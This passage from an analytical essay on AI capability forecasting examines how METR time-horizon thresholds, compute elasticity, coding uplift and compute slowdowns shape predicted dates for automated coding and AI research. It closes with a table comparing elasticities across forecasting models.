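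The horizon also depends on the kind of task. The same note reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its screen than for software work, and a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

### How much compute a longer horizon takes

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how time horizon grows with training compute when algorithms stay the same. They used Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families whose developers trained different sizes by nearly the same methods. They ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, though less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from other benchmarks.

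On logarithmic axes, a single slope fitted all 30 data points fairly well, with an R² of 0.91 after allowing for differences in level. The fit flattened at the largest sizes, perhaps because the Llama models all trained on the same amount of text, which was too little for the largest ones. Whitfill and colleagues used the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues to calculate how much compute would have been needed to reach each model's loss with the best balance of size and data. This adjustment raised the R² to 0.95.

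They put the slope at about 0.454. Inverting it gives

required effective compute ∝ (required horizon)^2.2

so a horizon ten times longer takes about 160 times as much effective compute. The elasticity is about a third of the Direct Approach's. The formula also gives a price for reliability. If the 80% horizon is one fifth of the 50% horizon, doing the same task at 80% instead of 50% takes about 35 times as much compute. Going from 50% to 99% would take about 130,000 times as much, though this relies on the untested end of METR's curve.

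Two model families covering about four orders of magnitude of compute are weak evidence for a general law. Errors in measuring time horizons also cause errors in the compute estimates. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the effective compute corresponding to the two ends differs by a factor of about 200.

### The horizon at which coding counts as automated

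The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, built its December 2025 model around a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI developer. The modellers first choose the 80% time horizon that such a system would need. They then convert METR's trend over time into a trend over effective compute and extend it to the chosen horizon, which gives the compute requirement. They prefer this method to comparisons with the brain because benchmarks measure what AI systems can do.

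Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, chose a horizon of three years of human work. His colleague Eli Lifland chose about 125 years. With an elasticity of 2.2, Lifland's choice requires about 3,700 times as much effective compute as Kokotajlo's.

These figures seem strange if taken literally, since nobody hires a programmer for a 125-year project. One reader called both figures "complete overkill" for automating enough coding that experiments and research judgement would become the bottleneck. Kokotajlo agreed that 125 years was overkill, and said this was a large part of why his own figure was lower. Another reader defended a high figure as an allowance for tacit knowledge. METR's tasks are self-contained, while an employee's work depends on a particular code base, on colleagues and on decisions nobody wrote down.

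If that is the reason, the allowance should match the gap between benchmarks and real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons estimated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google had reported for their internal work. The benchmark horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. At a ratio of 40, Kokotajlo's three years on benchmark tasks would correspond to about a month of real work, and Lifland's 125 years to about three years. Neither figure is absurd when read this way. But the ratio may not hold, because Naam also found that the gap was growing.

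The meaning of a horizon of years is also unclear. In its note, METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or with none. None of METR's tasks involves repeated exchanges with a person, so its data cannot show which reading is correct.

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the task length he required for the Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time of horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and the group switched to newer METR data. Cutting the required length to a third removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate, so the lower threshold probably accounts for less than half of the change.

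### Whether doublings get easier

At a steady rate of one doubling every four months, a tenfold error in the required horizon moves the date by only 13 months. Whether the rate stays steady matters more. The AI Futures Model includes a "doubling difficulty growth factor", which sets how much effective compute each doubling takes compared with the one before. A factor of 1 makes every doubling equally hard, and a factor of 0.9 makes each one 10% easier than the last.

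If effective compute grows at a constant rate, the same factor applies to calendar time. If the first doubling takes time T and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, with d below 1, then n doublings take T(1 − d^n)/(1 − d). Infinitely many doublings would take T/(1 − d), which is 55 months for a first doubling of 5.5 months and a factor of 0.9. The next table gives new calculations of the years needed to get from an 80% horizon of half an hour to each of three possible requirements.

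| Factor | One year of work | Three years | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 8.7 |
| 0.95 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

Raising the threshold from one year to 125 years hardly changes the forecast date with a factor of 0.9, but moves it by more than three years with a factor of 1. The differences are larger in the full model, because growth in compute slows around 2030 and any requirement that developers haven't met by then takes much longer to meet. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note from February 2026, reports that changing this factor alone can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. With Kokotajlo's original settings, a steady exponential gave 2034, five years later than his preferred assumption did.

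His argument for a factor below 1 starts from the claim that some future AI will outperform people on tasks of every length. Such a system would have an infinite time horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. The time horizon must therefore grow faster than exponentially at some point, either gradually or in a jump.

One reader replied that this argument concerns the scale of measurement, not the difficulty of automating coding. Suppose a forecaster believes that automating coding takes a certain amount of effective compute, and sets the threshold at a three-year horizon because a steady exponential would reach three years with that much compute. If the trend bends upward instead, models will reach three years sooner, but automating coding will still take the same amount of compute, so the forecaster should raise the required horizon. The modellers answered that a very long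 horizon would be direct evidence of an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo acknowledged, though, that the right requirement was "kinda up in the air" once the shape of the trend changed, because the shape affects what a horizon means. The shape of the trend and the required horizon are therefore hard to vary separately, and a test that changes one while holding the other fixed may overstate the uncertainty.

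### Replacing the horizon with a speedup

By mid-2026 the AI Futures Project had come to give coding uplift more weight than time horizon in setting its threshold. Coding uplift is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. In its second update of the year, the group wrote that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

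In the simple version of this method, uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The group's full model implies a required uplift of 32, which adds less than four months. A tenfold error in the requirement would add 17 months, slightly more than with time horizons. But an error that large is much less likely here, because the candidate requirements are 20 and 32, while those for time horizons are one year and 125 years.

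Some of the uncertainty now lies in the starting point rather than the requirement. Kokotajlo treated an uplift of 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value, while a survey of Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4. Uplift minus one is therefore 0.04 or 3, a 75-fold difference that corresponds to about 31 months. METR thought its figure was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part, and employees may overestimate their own speedup. Further studies can narrow this gap, but no experiment today can show what horizon an Automated Coder will need.

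The group's forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue all gave similar dates. The same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views.

METR's February note also does not use time horizons. It models the share of AI research and development that AI can automate as an S-shaped function of effective compute, and gives a median date of 2032 for 99% automation. Near the top of the curve, the share left to people falls as a power of effective compute. Shrinking that share tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, takes 32 to 16,000 times as much effective compute, depending on how quickly automation spreads.

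Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They based this on a METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. The estimate was new evidence about the speed of progress, but it does little to show which time horizon forecasts should have required.

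### Why higher thresholds slip more when compute slows

Whitfill and colleagues ask what happens to these forecasts if developers can't keep expanding compute at the current rate. They treat time horizon as a function of effective compute, and assume that algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments. Time horizon and research compute both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. Given these assumptions, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of compute, so if compute grew half as fast, the time horizon would too.

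OpenAI projects that growth in its computing budget will slow from about 2028. Including this slowdown moves the forecast date at which AI completes one-month tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the forecast date is seven years later than the simple trend implies.

The 80% milestone slips further because more of the doublings needed to reach it fall in the slow period. If horizons double every seven months until 2028 and every 21 months after that, each doubling still to come in 2028 adds 14 months of delay. A milestone 3.4 doublings away at that point slips by four years. If the 80% horizon is one fifth of the 50% horizon, the same milestone at 80% is 2.3 doublings further off and slips by nearly seven years. Choosing a longer task has the same effect as choosing a higher success rate. An error in the threshold therefore shifts the forecast date only a little if developers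 reach the milestone before the slowdown, and much more if they don't.

The delays grow if returns to compute diminish, as the flattening in the original data may suggest. With diminishing returns, Whitfill and colleagues found that the milestone for week-long tasks was delayed by seven years instead of two. The delays shrink if AI speeds up algorithmic research, which their main model excludes by assuming that compute, not labour, limits progress.

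### The forecast against the figures for November 2026

Time horizons have since grown faster than the trend these forecasts started from. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. Doubling every seven months would have brought the horizon to only about seven hours over the same period.

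A month of work is 167 hours, or 2.6 doublings beyond 27 hours. Models would reach it at 50% reliability around September 2027 at the current rate, or in mid-2028 at the old rate of one doubling every seven months. Both dates are earlier than 2029 and 2033, and come before most of the slowdown that OpenAI projected. If the 80% horizon is again one fifth as long as the 50% horizon, models would reach a month of work at 80% reliability in the spring of 2028 at the current rate.

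The level of the horizon is less certain than its growth. The 27-hour figure comes from a different set of tasks than the earlier figures, and METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its previous set. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an elasticity of 2.2, that factor corresponds to a sixfold change in compute, but to only about four months of horizon growth at the current rate.

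The faster doubling is compatible with the link between horizons and compute, but something other than the amount of training compute must have sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from earlier in 2026, attributes the change to the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning. Its author expected growth to slow once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. Another possible cause is AI's growing contribution to research, which Whitfill and colleagues' main model leaves out.

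The new figures also allow a rough check on the elasticity. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold a year. Effective compute grows about 50-fold a year on Epoch AI's best guesses for training compute, algorithms and data. If that growth in compute produces the tenfold longer horizon, the elasticity is 1.7. Epoch AI's 80% interval for algorithms and data gives elasticities of 1.0 to 2.4. The slope from Llama and Qwen is toward the upper end of that range.

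### The elasticities compared

The uncertainty in a compute estimate depends on the elasticity and on how widely the plausible thresholds vary. In the Direct Approach, the staff poll's range for k produces a spread of 11.5 to 13.3 orders of magnitude of compute. In Bio Anchors, effective horizon lengths spanning a factor of a billion produce a spread of about nine orders of magnitude. If every doubling is equally hard, required time horizons of one to 125 years produce a spread of 4.6 orders of magnitude, which is still a factor of about 40,000. That spread covers only the automation of coding, which would come before any transformation of the economy.

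The table gives the elasticity for each forecast. The figures for the AI Futures Model come from applying Whitfill and colleagues' slope to its required horizons. The lower figure is for the case where each doubling is 10% easier than the last.

| Forecast | Threshold | Basis | Elasticity | Change in compute for a tenfold error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Approach | Length of text over which a judge cannot tell model from expert | Length of a scientific paper; staff poll | 5.6 to 6.5 | 400,000-fold to 3-million-fold |
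| Bio Anchors | Effective horizon length, 1 second to 32 years | Judgement about how soon training gives feedback | 1 by construction; 0.83 from the central figures | 7-fold to 10-fold |
| Davidson's model and GATE | Compute requirement itself | Estimates in the style of Bio Anchors | 1 by definition | 10-fold |
| AI Futures Model | 80% time horizon of 1 to 125 years | Judgement about what replacing a coding staff requires | 2.2, or about 0.5 if doublings get easier | 160-fold, or 3-fold |
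| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon of one month at 50% or 80% | Illustrative milestone | 2.2 | 160-fold |
| METR's simpler model | Share of AI research left to people, 1% | Judgement about how quickly automation spreads | 1.5 to 4.2 | 32-fold to 16,000-fold |
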